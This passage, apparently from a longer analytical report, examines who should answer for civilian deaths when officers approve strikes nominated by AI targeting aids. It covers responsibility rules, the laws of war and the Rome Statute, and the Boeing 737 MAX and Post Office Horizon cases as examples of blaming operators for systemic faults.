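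The promise is sound but limited, since an army can keep it just by writing somebody's name into the procedure. Longo argues that a nominal supervisor closes none of the four gaps. Drawing on work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, he holds that effective oversight requires the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. An operator who lacks these ends up in a moral crumple zone. Sparrow foresaw the same result for commanders. The only way he found to ensure that somebody answered for the dead was to assign responsibility to an officer, who might then be punished for things no officer could control.

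Suppose the army that struck the depot has a rule that whoever approves a strike is responsible for it. On the day of the strike, the ministry can truthfully announce that a human made the decision and name the officer who made it. This closes the responsibility gap on paper. It also closes the retribution gap, because people who want someone punished have a culprit. But the rule did not give the officer more time or put the agency's report on her screen. The data office and the supplier also have little reason to volunteer what they knew, since responsibility has already been assigned to her.

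Suppose the army sees that this is unfair and decides to excuse any approver who followed procedure. The officer did follow it, because it didn't require her to ask about missing vehicles. She is therefore cleared of all nine points of blame, including the two she deserved. Investigators turn to the data office, which replies that its register is only one source and that an officer confirms every target. The supplier points to a contract that makes the army responsible for checking nominations. The commander says he relied on a certified system with a human in the loop. All three defend themselves by pointing to the officer's check, but nobody has to answer for that check under the new rule, so no one takes the blame she was carrying.

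This rule could also make approvers careless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that people who can legitimately avoid blame have less incentive to prevent harm. An officer who knows following the procedure will protect her has less reason to pick up the phone when a depot has no vehicles.

Excusing the officer works better if somebody upstream has to answer in her place. The army could require the head of the data office to explain why the register was out of date, the supplier to disclose its trial results, and the commander to defend the two-minute limit. The officer would still have to explain why she did not mention the vehicles. This would bring the blame people receive closer to what they deserve, but suppliers may charge more or refuse to sell on such terms. The data office could also become a new crumple zone if the blame falls on a clerk who had thousands of reports to enter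 and no help.

None of these arrangements should produce blame in every case. Suppose the same depot had stood empty for years, the families moved in an hour before the strike, and nobody had told the army. The register was current that morning, the aid had no known fault, and the officer had time to make every check available to her. Under the rule that the approver is responsible, she would still be blamed. Under the rule that excuses her, the result would be right, because nobody deserves blame in this case.

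By Kiener's standard, the people who planned and approved the strike would still owe the families' relatives an explanation, even though they did nothing wrong. Matthias notes that societies already spread the losses from blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, so the state could pay compensation without first finding a culprit.

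## Whether commanders answer for AI-supported decisions by role and by law

A rule that makes the approver responsible for every strike will sometimes punish an officer who did everything right. Many officers would defend the rule anyway, because armed forces have long expected commanders to answer for whatever happens under their command. This is role responsibility, which comes with an office regardless of what its holder personally did. If a ship runs aground while the captain is asleep, the captain still answers for it.

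The best case for extending this rule to approvers starts with incentives. An officer who will answer for a decision aid's mistakes has reason to ask how old its data are, and to complain if nobody can tell her. The rule is also hard to evade. In the depot case, the commander, the data office and the supplier each said that checking was somebody else's job. If the rules name a person in advance, that person cannot use this excuse. Investigators also don't have to prove what the officer noticed in the minute before she approved, which often only she knows. Finally, she knew the terms of the post when she accepted it and its rank.

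### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens develop this defence furthest, in a 2015 article. They accept Sparrow's view that neither the programmers nor the machine can take the blame for what a fully autonomous weapon does. Their solution is "blank check" responsibility. Before an army deploys such a weapon, the person in charge, perhaps a president or a general, publicly agrees to take the blame or praise for whatever it does, as a condition of holding the office. Nobody has to trace a causal link from that person to a particular killing, because the agreement makes that person responsible.

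They concede that scapegoaters also hold people responsible for events they had no causal link to. In their view, a commander who gives informed and unforced consent is not a scapegoat, because she is vouching for the weapon. If she doubts that it will behave as it should, she should refuse to sign, and if nobody will sign, the army should not deploy it. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would accept such terms, and think the answers might be enough to halt the development of these weapons.

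One difficulty is that consent can transfer a burden without creating guilt. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults, but she has not defaulted herself. A general who vouches for a weapon may likewise owe the victims' families an explanation, and perhaps owe the army her resignation, without deserving blame. Champagne and Tonkens reply that responsibility need not depend on having caused the harm. Blaming the general for deploying the weapon is easier to justify if she knew the risk was too high. But she would then be blamed for what she did, and her agreement to take responsibility would add little beyond a public record.

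Champagne and Tonkens's proposal concerns weapons that choose their own goals. An army that makes approvers answer for everything a decision aid nominates applies the same idea much lower in the ranks, where the conditions for fair consent are harder to meet. The duty officer who approved the strike on the depot probably did not choose her post, because junior officers usually go where the army sends them. Champagne and Tonkens say that if someone is forced to accept responsibility, it arguably falls on whoever forced them. The duty officer was also poorly informed, because the supplier had not disclosed the aid's fault.

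She could refuse any single nomination, but she could not refuse the two-minute limit on each one. Champagne and Tonkens would let frontline soldiers formally declare that they are unwilling to use a weapon and do not accept partial responsibility for it. With that option, she could have put on record that two minutes was too short, and her commander would have had to answer for keeping the limit.

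The junior officer's rank gave her no power to fix the system. The commander could have allowed more time, and a general could have demanded the supplier's trial results before buying the aid. The argument from incentives for holding people answerable therefore applies much more strongly to them than to her. She still had some influence, since even a junior officer can report that a tool is unreliable.

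Champagne and Tonkens also consider a cynic's objection that after the authorities punish one commander, another will sign and the killing will start again. They answer that people learn from experience, so leaders should become less willing to sign after repeated disasters. This is plausible for a president, whose name everybody knows, but less convincing for a duty officer, whom the army can replace on the next shift while the decision aid stays in use.

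Answerability may also make commanders reject good advice. Simpson's *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* discusses AlphaGo, the program that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Move 37 of the second game baffled the experts watching. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, and later commentary treated the move as decisive.

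A commander who receives a strange plan from an AI system may be unable to tell whether it is brilliant or a mistake. If she rejects it, she can defend her decision by ordinary military standards, but she may lose a decisive advantage. If she follows it, she answers for a decision she could not properly assess. Simpson argues that gaps in blame can therefore arise even with a human in the loop. The problem is worse for plans than for targets. Nobody may see the point of a plan until later, but whether a building is a military objective is already a fact when the officer approves the strike, so she can ask for evidence.

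### Moral injury

People who agree to carry blame can still be harmed by carrying it. Soldiers suffer moral injury when they feel that something they did, or that their own side made them part of, betrayed their deepest beliefs about right and wrong, and the damage can last long after the event.

Devitt calls the soldiers at risk "cooked apples", meaning good soldiers whose army has put them in an untenable position. They differ from bad apples, who kill civilians on purpose, and mad apples, who have lost the ability to navigate decisions in war. Devitt describes two ways working with AI can injure good soldiers. An operator may watch targets so closely that harming them becomes unbearable, or she may end up in a moral crumple zone, where she may blame herself even if nobody else does.

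The evidence about how often this happens is indirect. Devitt cites a 2019 air force study that found post-traumatic stress disorder in about six per cent of drone pilots, and stresses that most pilots suffer neither that disorder nor moral injury. But drone pilots do a different job from officers who approve a decision aid's nominations, and post-traumatic stress is not the same as moral injury.

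If Devitt is right about how operators cope, though, the argument from incentives is weaker. Some operators may rely on the automation even more to feel less responsible, while others may bypass it to regain control. So the threat of blame could make some officers less careful and others less willing to use a sound tool.

Devitt suggests interviewing operators about the points in a decision where they felt responsible, free to use their own judgment and capable of deciding. An army could do this in exercises before it makes anyone sign. The answers would show whether officers feel able to carry the responsibility, but not whether they are. Shaw and Nave's participants, for example, felt more confident with a chatbot, even though it was often wrong.

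### The duty to verify a target

Under the laws of war, a person who approves an attack must be careful but need not be right. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, covers those who "plan or decide upon an attack". They must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military and take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes the article as binding custom, which applies even to states that have not joined the treaty.

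In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006), a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, writes that the duty requires attackers to use the most effective means reasonably available, but not to own sophisticated surveillance equipment. If they are in doubt, they must get more information before they attack. When a target appears suddenly, they can check faster but must still leave room for practical precautions.

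This is demanding for the depot officer. The missing vehicles gave her a reason for doubt, and she could have called the intelligence desk. The major also fell short because he could have opened the drone report. The captain could not open it, so she has a better defence.

Quéguiner writes that each link in a chain of decisions has its own level of liability. Intelligence services are responsible for unreliable information. The people who decide on the attack are responsible if they had reliable information but chose wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith.

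In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, argues that introducing AI does not remove these links, because people still choose its data and settings. Targeting platforms let planners choose which datasets to use and can flag old data. In her view, planners who fail to configure these platforms properly breach the duty of precaution before any officer sees a recommendation.

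The duty may be stricter still when the target is a person. Quéguiner discusses American strikes in Iraq in 2003 that relied on evidence, such as satellite phone intercepts, that an important enemy figure was in a building. He argues that an attacker who targets a specific individual must know for certain that person's name and function. If the +972 sources described Lavender accurately, officers who checked only that a target was male fell far short of that standard.

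### What the approver could have known

Investigators have to judge the approver on the information reasonably available to her at the time. When Algeria joined the Protocol, it declared that it interprets "everything feasible" as whatever is feasible given the circumstances, information and means available at that moment, in a text reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. According to Just Security, the United States considers an attack compliant if it rests on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful. A sincere but negligent belief does not make the attack lawful, although it may reduce the officer's culpability.

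These rules protect the approver from being judged in hindsight, but they don't settle whose information counts. In the depot case, the relief agency had told the army's data office about the families months earlier. An inquiry into whether the duty officer was careless should ask what she knew and could have found out in two minutes. It should also ask why the data office's information never reached her, in order to decide whether the army did everything feasible. If it asks only about the officer, it may clear her, or reprimand her for not phoning, without examining the register.

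### From a breach to a war crime

An approver who breaches the duty to verify has not necessarily committed a crime. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a crime under either the Protocol or the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC). Both treaties describe unlawful attacks as positive acts, such as directing or launching an attack.

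This wording creates a problem when a machine attacks unless a human stops it, because the human's fault is then an omission. Most national legal systems can punish someone who fails to act despite a duty to do so. The drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about the legal effect of the deletion. The treaties apply more easily to an approver who clicks to authorise a strike, because she has acted, but a prosecutor still has to prove her state of mind at the time.

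Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless otherwise provided. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The main dispute is about recklessness. The table applies Bo's account to an approver whose strike hits a home.

| State of mind | What the approver thinks | Protocol I | Rome Statute |
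| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | She wants to hit the family | Enough | Enough |
| Practical certainty | She is virtually sure that she will hit the family | Enough | Enough |
| Recklessness | She sees a real risk that it is a home and goes ahead | Enough, on one interpretation | Not enough |
| Negligence | The risk never occurs to her, although it should | Not enough | Not enough |

Bo reports that lawyers still disagree about *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts it. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) interprets the ICC's Katanga judgment as excluding both *dolus eventualis* and recklessness.

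Bo (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap*, argues that the law should cover recklessness as well as intent. A rule limited to intent would miss an officer who knowingly accepts that an AI-supported attack may kill civilians. But every commander who fights near civilians accepts some risk to them, and the laws of war permit some civilian deaths. A recklessness rule would therefore have to separate unjustified risks from lawful ones, and commanders may not trust courts to do that after a disaster.

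Bo thinks the broader rule would not apply in most cases even if courts adopted it, because working with machines changes what people notice and understand. It might apply to the depot officer, but only if she realised that the missing vehicles could mean civilians. The major never opened the report, so he was negligent at most, and the captain had no warning.

Prosecutors can still use a failure to check as evidence of a guilty mind. In the Asser Institute's article on the Minab strike, in which American missiles hit a primary school in February 2026, Bo argues that the targeteers' failures were so obvious that they would struggle to deny intent or conscious acceptance of the risk. According to Just Security, an error rooted in an old database falls well short of intent. They disagree about how much a court can infer from carelessness. The inference is weaker when an approver relied on a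 confident recommendation, because she has an innocent explanation for not checking.

If an AI targeting aid is known to get one nomination in ten wrong, an officer who approves a single strike does not know that it will hit a civilian. But a commander who orders 50 strikes from the aid's nominations can be almost sure that at least one target is wrong, with a probability of 99.5 per cent if the errors are independent. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. His lawyer would answer that the crime is directing an attack against civilians, and that he aimed each strike at someone he believed to be a fighter. No court had tried a case about AI-supported targeting when Bo reviewed the law in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative* (2025).

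### Honest mistakes and orders

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excuses a defendant if it means she lacked the required state of mind. The article does not expressly require the mistake to be reasonable. An officer who honestly mistakes a home for a command post does not intend to attack a home, even if she was careless.

Kevin Jon Heller points out that this was already true without AI. A soldier who fires at a vehicle because he genuinely believes it is an enemy tank is not a war criminal. Heller concludes that accountability gaps count against autonomous weapons only if they are larger than those that already exist with human soldiers, and he expects machines to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do. Bo replies that nobody should treat the existing gap as inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can compare human errors with machine errors, because reliable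 figures for human errors are lacking and each kind of error often causes the other. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can blame someone else's estimate or intelligence.

Heller is right that an honest mistake should keep an individual out of prison for a crime of intent. But his comparison does not settle whether the army was at fault, because a soldier who misjudges a shape in the dust differs from an officer whose own side gave her a false identification. Bo cites the idea of a forced error, a human mistake that earlier failures in the system made inevitable, and the captain's approval comes close to one. A persuasive decision aid also strengthens the defence of mistake, because the confidence score that misled the officer helps show that her mistake was honest.

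The lieutenant cannot plead the same mistake, because she told her colonel that the building looked like a home. She can plead that he ordered her to approve the strike, but Article 33 excuses her only if she was legally obliged to obey, she did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Duress is a separate defence, but it requires a threat of death or serious bodily harm, so fear for her career would not be enough. Her objection therefore counts in her favour morally but could be used as evidence against her in court, so an officer who understood this might keep her doubts to herself.

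### Why the commander may escape as well

Command responsibility is the doctrine that makes superiors liable for subordinates' crimes which they failed to prevent or punish. Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets out what a prosecutor has to prove against a military commander:

1. Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
2. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.
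3. The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it.
4. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation.

Just Security describes the third requirement as actual knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information. The International Criminal Court's Rome Statute applies that standard to civilian superiors. For military commanders, it is enough that they should have known, so carelessness can count against a commander where it would not count against the approver.

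The first requirement blocks most cases that begin with a faulty recommendation. If the depot officer made an honest mistake, she committed no war crime, so her commander did not fail to prevent one. The prosecutor cannot treat the decision aid as the offender instead. As the academic website Rethinking SLIC points out, command responsibility requires an underlying crime, and a machine cannot commit one because it has no guilty mind. A commander who orders an unlawful attack can still be liable for giving the order, but the prosecutor must prove the commander's own intent and knowledge.

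### Convictions, reprimands and payments

Even if an investigation finds that nobody committed a war crime, armies can discipline people on much weaker grounds, and a state can be responsible when none of its officers is. The table compares the main routes to accountability.

| Route | Who answers | What has to be shown | Effect of an approver's honest mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War crime | An individual | Intent and knowledge, under the Rome Statute | Normally no conviction |
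| Command responsibility | A superior | A subordinate's crime and a failure to prevent or punish it | Usually no crime to answer for |
| Dereliction of duty in US military law | A uniformed service member | A duty that she knew or should have known, and at least a negligent failure to perform it | No defence if she was negligent |
| Reprimand or removal from post | A member of the armed forces | Conduct that superiors judge unsatisfactory | Little protection |
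| State responsibility | The state | A breach of the laws of war | Depends on whether the belief was reasonable |

Just Security considers dereliction of duty a more realistic criminal charge than a war crime because it does not require intent to hit civilians. But it applies only to uniformed personnel. A civilian analyst who let the register go out of date, or an engineer at the supplier, could not face this charge even if either had contributed more than the officer.

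Because criminal thresholds are high, courts may convict no one while reprimands concentrate blame on the approver. Prosecutors need evidence of what someone thought, but superiors can reprimand an approver if she had a duty and there is some sign that she neglected it. Her name is in the log, and she had a duty to check. The faults elsewhere lie in databases, contracts and staffing decisions that investigators may need months to understand. The approver is therefore the easiest to hold accountable, although *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024) describes each person, decision and technology involved in a use of force as a point at which accountability can succeed or fail.

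A reprimand could be fair to the depot officer, who ignored something odd and bears a small share of the fault. It becomes unfair when the public takes it as an explanation for eleven deaths, or when it is the only sanction. The victims' families may find it lenient for the same reason. Devitt notes that after the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, twelve people received sanctions such as reprimands and retraining, but the medical charity that ran the hospital never learned who was ultimately responsible.

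Holding the state responsible avoids the need to find one person to blame. Article 25 of the Rome Statute does not affect state responsibility, and Quéguiner writes that a breach of the duty of precaution gives rise to international responsibility. But if the army took every feasible precaution and the strike was lawful, there may be no breach, and so no reparation for the state to make.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof addresses this problem in *War Torts* (2022), which Bo quotes for its claim that the law of armed conflict has a "built-in accountability gap". A tort is a wrong for which someone owes compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. Crootof proposes that states should pay for the civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, even when the act was lawful. In the depot case, the families would not have to prove what the officer thought or work through the supplier's contract.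 The army would also have a financial reason to correct an aid that kept producing costly errors.

States would first have to agree to Crootof's proposal to compensate victims, and those that bomb most have the least reason to. A rich government might also treat the payments as a routine expense. Compensation would not clear the approver's name either, because a ministry could pay the relatives and still tell reporters that she was to blame. The army would still need a fair way to judge its officers.

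### Official statements about human responsibility

Governments mostly address human responsibility in texts about autonomous weapons, and these texts only partly apply to decision aids. The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, quoted by Simpson, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A program that waits for an officer's approval falls outside this definition, even if the officer approves everything it nominates.

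According to Just Security, American targeting doctrine requires current target data and a review of all sources of intelligence, so officers may not simply accept a label from a database. Targeting officers, military lawyers and the commander who approves the strike share responsibility for checking. Just Security concludes that a human must remain accountable at the point of approval. That is a reasonable minimum, but the doctrine also imposes duties well before that point.

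The British government told the UN Secretary-General that there is "no gap in the application of IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the laws of war) to autonomy in weapons. *What is meant by "an accountability gap"?* quotes the submission. The claim is compatible with what Bo says about criminal law, because an army can break rules that fully apply to an attack without any individual having the intent that a conviction requires. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy also makes teams of humans and machines the default approach, as Bo notes, so most British cases should involve a human whose share of the decision is hard to separate from the machine's.

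Multilateral statements are broader. According to the Geneva Graduate Institute, delegations to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons seem to agree that legal responsibility "will lie with the human". An army could satisfy this by naming the duty officer as the responsible human. Bo quotes a guiding principle, adopted by states under the UN weapons convention, that calls for accountability for "developing, deploying and using" emerging weapons. Applied to the depot, this principle would also require answers from the supplier that did not disclose its trial results and the commander who set the two-minute limit.

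## How blaming approvers hides repeated faults in a decision aid

If the army disciplined only the officer who approved the strike on the depot, its decision aid would keep giving old records as much weight as new ones. This weighting is a systematic fault, a fault in a decision aid or its data that repeatedly produces the same kind of error.

Suppose that two weeks later the aid wrongly nominates a disused barracks that now houses a school, and a different officer, in another headquarters, approves it. His superiors don't know about the depot, so they look only into what he did that night, find that he could have asked for a newer photograph, and send him on a refresher course. A month later a third officer approves a strike on a fuel store that has become a market, and receives a reprimand. The army now has three closed files, each about one person's misjudgment. Nobody has compared them,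 so nobody has noticed that all three nominations came from records more than two years old.

Repeated faults in a decision aid can stay hidden without a cover-up. Each investigator may have found a real lapse, since an approver could nearly always have done something better. But once the investigator has that explanation for the strike, there is little reason to keep looking.

Some faults show up only when someone compares many cases. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a program that allocated extra care to high-risk patients in the United States. It used past healthcare spending to measure how ill people were. Black patients spend far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have seen this pattern.

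### One hundred careful approvers

Suppose 100 equally careful approvers each sign 20 recommendations from an aid that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The errors fall at random and nobody can detect them, so the approvers sign them all. Each approver has about a 36 per cent chance of signing no errors (0.95²⁰), a 38 per cent chance of signing exactly one (20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹), and a 26 per cent chance of signing two or more.

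An army that compared these records might commend the 36 approvers with no errors and investigate the 26 with two or more. About six of the 26 will have three errors, and one or two will have at least four. They will look negligent beside colleagues with clean records, even though the difference is due to chance.

Retraining will then seem to work. The 26 have averaged about 2.4 errors each. If the army sends them on a course that teaches them nothing, they will average one error each over their next 20 recommendations, like everybody else, which is less than half their earlier figure. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, because people picked out for an extreme result tend to get a more ordinary one next time. About seven of the 26 will have two or more errors again, and the army may decide that those seven are beyond help and remove them. The approvers in the 100 posts will still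 let through about 100 errors in every 2,000 recommendations.

Someone who pools all 2,000 decisions will find about 100 errors, distributed among the approvers roughly as they would be by chance. That is a reason to suspect the aid, but a feature shared by the errors is better evidence. Suppose all 100 errors are among 200 recommendations that came from old records. Half of those recommendations are then wrong, and none of the other 1,800 are. A single approver will have seen about two recommendations from old records, one of them wrong, and can't conclude anything from that.

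### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. Its flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and the one it was using gave a false reading. The captain brought the nose back up more than 20 times, and each time the software pushed it down again.

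Another crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft the previous evening. With a third pilot helping in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that MCAS used and landed safely. But their written report left out the stall warning and the procedure they had used. The engineers therefore treated the problem as an instrument fault, and the next crew took off without knowing what had happened.

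Early accounts of the crash focused on maintenance and the crew. When Indonesian investigators published their preliminary report in November, Boeing issued a statement describing the repairs to the aircraft and pointing out that the investigators had not reported whether the pilots switched off the motor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had already ordered airlines to put that procedure in their flight manuals. Other aircraft of the same model stayed in service with the same software. On 10 March 2019, after another false sensor reading, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

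The Indonesian investigators' final report, published in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors. Several concerned Boeing, which had let MCAS depend on a single sensor, made wrong assumptions about how pilots would react and left the software out of the pilots' manuals. Others concerned a wrongly calibrated sensor, the incomplete report from the previous flight and poor coordination between the two pilots. The first officer had struggled with emergency procedures in training.

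Ethiopian investigators attributed the second crash to MCAS in their 2022 final report. The crew had switched off the motor, as the new instructions required, but could not bring the nose up by hand and later switched the motor back on. The American and French investigators, the NTSB and the BEA, agreed that MCAS had contributed but objected that the report neglected the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce engine thrust.

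In 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives published the harshest findings on Boeing. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds, but one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012. Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities. Boeing told regulators that MCAS's success on a military tanker, the KC-46, was evidence enough, although the MAX version differed in ways that pilots did not know about.

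The two crashes fit the masking mechanism only in part. The software acted without the pilots' approval, and the fault did not stay hidden for long. Boeing had identified the role of MCAS within weeks of the first crash and was working on a software change. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. But treating the first crash largely as a problem with the pilots' response made a reminder to pilots look like an adequate stopgap. Blaming operators can therefore keep a fault in service even when the people responsible for the machine know about it.

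### The Post Office Horizon affair

The British Post Office affair fits the mechanism more closely. In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Most branches belong to subpostmasters, local shopkeepers who run them under contract. At the end of each accounting period, Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should hold, and the subpostmaster had to make up any shortfall. According to the Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the system had no function for disputing a figure, and a branch could not start a new period until its subpostmaster had declared the trading statement complete. Subpostmasters therefore had no practical way to refuse to approve Horizon's figures.

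Software bugs had produced many shortfalls that did not exist, but the Post Office put them down to dishonesty or, at best, carelessness, and expected each subpostmaster to prove otherwise. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on evidence from Horizon. Another 50 to 60 or more were prosecuted but not convicted. Thousands of others paid for losses that had never happened.

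When software errors produced shortfalls that subpostmasters could neither explain nor afford to repay, some falsified their accounts to cover them. Prosecutors could then show the court an entry that really was false. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concludes that lawyers often advised their clients to plead guilty to false accounting rather than risk a theft conviction, which would probably have meant immediate prison.

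The Post Office then used these convictions as evidence that the software worked. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, its head of product and branch accounting, wrote in an internal report that the record of prosecutions supported the view that subpostmasters were guilty and Horizon was not at fault. He also warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court, and that any sign of doubt about its systems would halt every prosecution.

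Subpostmasters could not see the pattern because each saw only one branch. Fujitsu held the record of every keystroke and the logs of known errors. The Court of Appeal knew of no case among the 42 before it in which the defence had received those error logs. When one defendant, Seema Misra, asked for Horizon data, Post Office staff objected to the cost, because their contract with Fujitsu limited how many requests they could make each year. Fujitsu could also alter a branch's accounts remotely, and the change would look like the subpostmaster's own work.

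Even when the Post Office knew of a bug, it did not always tell the branches affected. A 2010 note recorded that one bug was distorting the accounts of about 40 branches, none of which had heard about it. One risk listed in the note was that news of the bug would give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies".

Outsiders eventually connected the cases. In 2009 Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, published seven subpostmasters' stories together, and a campaign group formed the same year. About 555 people later sued the Post Office as a group. In 2019 the judge in that case found 25 bugs that could have affected branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had caused lasting errors.

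The Post Office could have done this pooling itself. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising it on prosecutions, recommended a single hub to collect every known defect, complaint and repair. Staff began a weekly conference call to do this. After the third call, Clarke heard that someone had ordered the minutes of an earlier call destroyed, and that some staff wanted no minutes at all. Once the complaints were in one document, the Post Office might have to show it to defendants.

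The affair was therefore more than a failure to compare files. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon launched that it could produce false data, and a number of Post Office employees knew or should have known. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", so Horizon is poor evidence of how long a fault would last in an organisation that was honestly trying to find it.

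The Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions in April 2021 (New Law Journal, *Court of Appeal criticises ‘egregious’ failures of disclosure & investigation*, 2021). The inquiry's first volume deals mainly with the harm to victims and their compensation, and leaves detailed evidence about who knew what to later volumes. In July 2026, the chairman wrote that the other five volumes were still some months away (Williams, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026). He had begun sending warning letters to the people and institutions he expected to criticise. The police are concentrating on 15 suspects out of more than 50 people of interest (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*), but prosecutors have yet to receive the files they need to decide on charges.

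### Why armies may take longer to notice

An officer who approves a strike on the wrong building may never find out, whereas a subpostmaster at least knew something was wrong, because the Post Office demanded money from her to cover the shortfalls Horizon showed. The people who could tell the officer are dead or on the other side of a front line, and an aerial photograph of the ruins won't show who was inside.

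In the example of the 100 approvers, somebody learned the result of every decision. Suppose instead that only one error in ten is discovered. About 90 of the approvers will then have a clean record and nine will have one known error. A given approver has less than half a per cent chance of having two or more. To the army, these will look like nine or ten unconnected mistakes by different officers, none of whom has a history of carelessness. If it pools the results, it will count about ten errors in 2,000 recommendations and may believe that its aid is right 99.5 per cent of the time.

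Secrecy makes it harder to connect the few errors that surface. The units that struck the depot, the barracks and the fuel store may each classify their inquiry, and an ally using the same aid may see none of those inquiries. The relatives of the dead can't compare cases as the subpostmasters did, because they usually don't know that a decision aid was involved. A journalist who suspects a pattern will have trouble finding out even how many strikes there were.

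Officers also change posts. If a tour of duty lasts six months, an officer may leave before she sees a second bad nomination, and the commander who remembers the first may leave soon after. The officer's successor then uses the aid without knowing about her doubts. Frequent software updates have a similar effect, because each version builds up only a short record before another replaces it. An army may then blame an old error on a version it no longer uses, even though the new version takes its addresses from the same register.

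The supplier may be the only party with records from every unit. If it keeps the logs on its own servers and charges the army to retrieve them, investigators will hesitate to request thousands of entries to explain one strike. They will usually request only those from the night of the strike, which are enough to judge the officer but not the decision aid. The supplier has little reason to volunteer the rest if it fears losing the contract.

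Armies do have some advantages over the Post Office. A general can order every headquarters to report its errors in the same format, and approvers who do not face theft charges, as subpostmasters did, have less reason to hide a bad nomination. But pooling the reports does not guarantee that anyone will fix the fault. An army may decide to accept the errors, as Israel's reportedly did with Lavender's 10 per cent error rate.

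### When the approvers are careless

Sometimes the aid works properly and the fault lies with some of the people using it. Suppose a different aid gives each of 100 approvers 20 nominations, five of them clearly marked "unconfirmed, check before approval". All five are wrong, and a phone call would reveal each error. Eighty approvers make the calls and stop every error. The other 20 never call, and approve all five. The army ends up with 100 wrong strikes, as in the earlier example, but here they all come from the same 20 approvers.

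| | Undetectable errors, equally careful approvers | Marked errors, 20 careless approvers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approvers with no errors | 36 | 80 |
| Approvers with one error | 38 | 0 |
| Approvers with two or more | 26 | 20 |
| Average errors in the last group | 2.4 | 5 |
| Total errors | About 100 | 100 |

In the second example, retraining or replacing the 20 people is the right remedy. The difference would also last, because the same people would do badly again in the next round.

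The distribution of errors can still mislead an investigator. If all 100 approvers were equally careless, their errors would be spread evenly, and the aid would seem to be at fault. If the old records all came from one province, the officers responsible for it would have far more errors than their colleagues and would seem careless. A fair comparison needs approvers who received similar nominations, ideally because the army assigned nominations at random.

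Better evidence would come from showing the same nominations, mixed with plenty of sound ones, to other qualified officers who do not know the outcomes. They would need the same screens and time limit as the original approvers. If they also approve the bad nominations, the original approvers were probably no worse than their peers. If they still approve them with an hour and access to every source, the errors were probably undetectable from a command post. If an extra ten minutes exposes most of the errors, the time limit is at fault.

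To measure the aid's own error rate, the army would have to check a random sample of the aid's nominations against independent evidence, such as a site visit or a source the aid did not use. Checking only the strikes that led to complaints would miss most of the errors. Records of what each approver opened and whom she called would help distinguish the major, who left a report unread, from the captain, who could not have reached it.

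The courts needed independent evidence for the same reason in the Horizon appeals. They called a prosecution a "Horizon case" if it depended on the system's data and had no independent evidence of an actual loss, according to a later judgment on the case-law database BAILII. In the three appeals that failed in 2021, the Post Office had argued that the reliability of Horizon was not essential to the prosecution. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry also accepts that some shortfalls will have come from mistakes by subpostmasters or their staff. By 2024 Parliament had given up on sorting the remaining cases one by one and quashed most of the convictions by statute, although ministers acknowledged that this might clear some guilty people.

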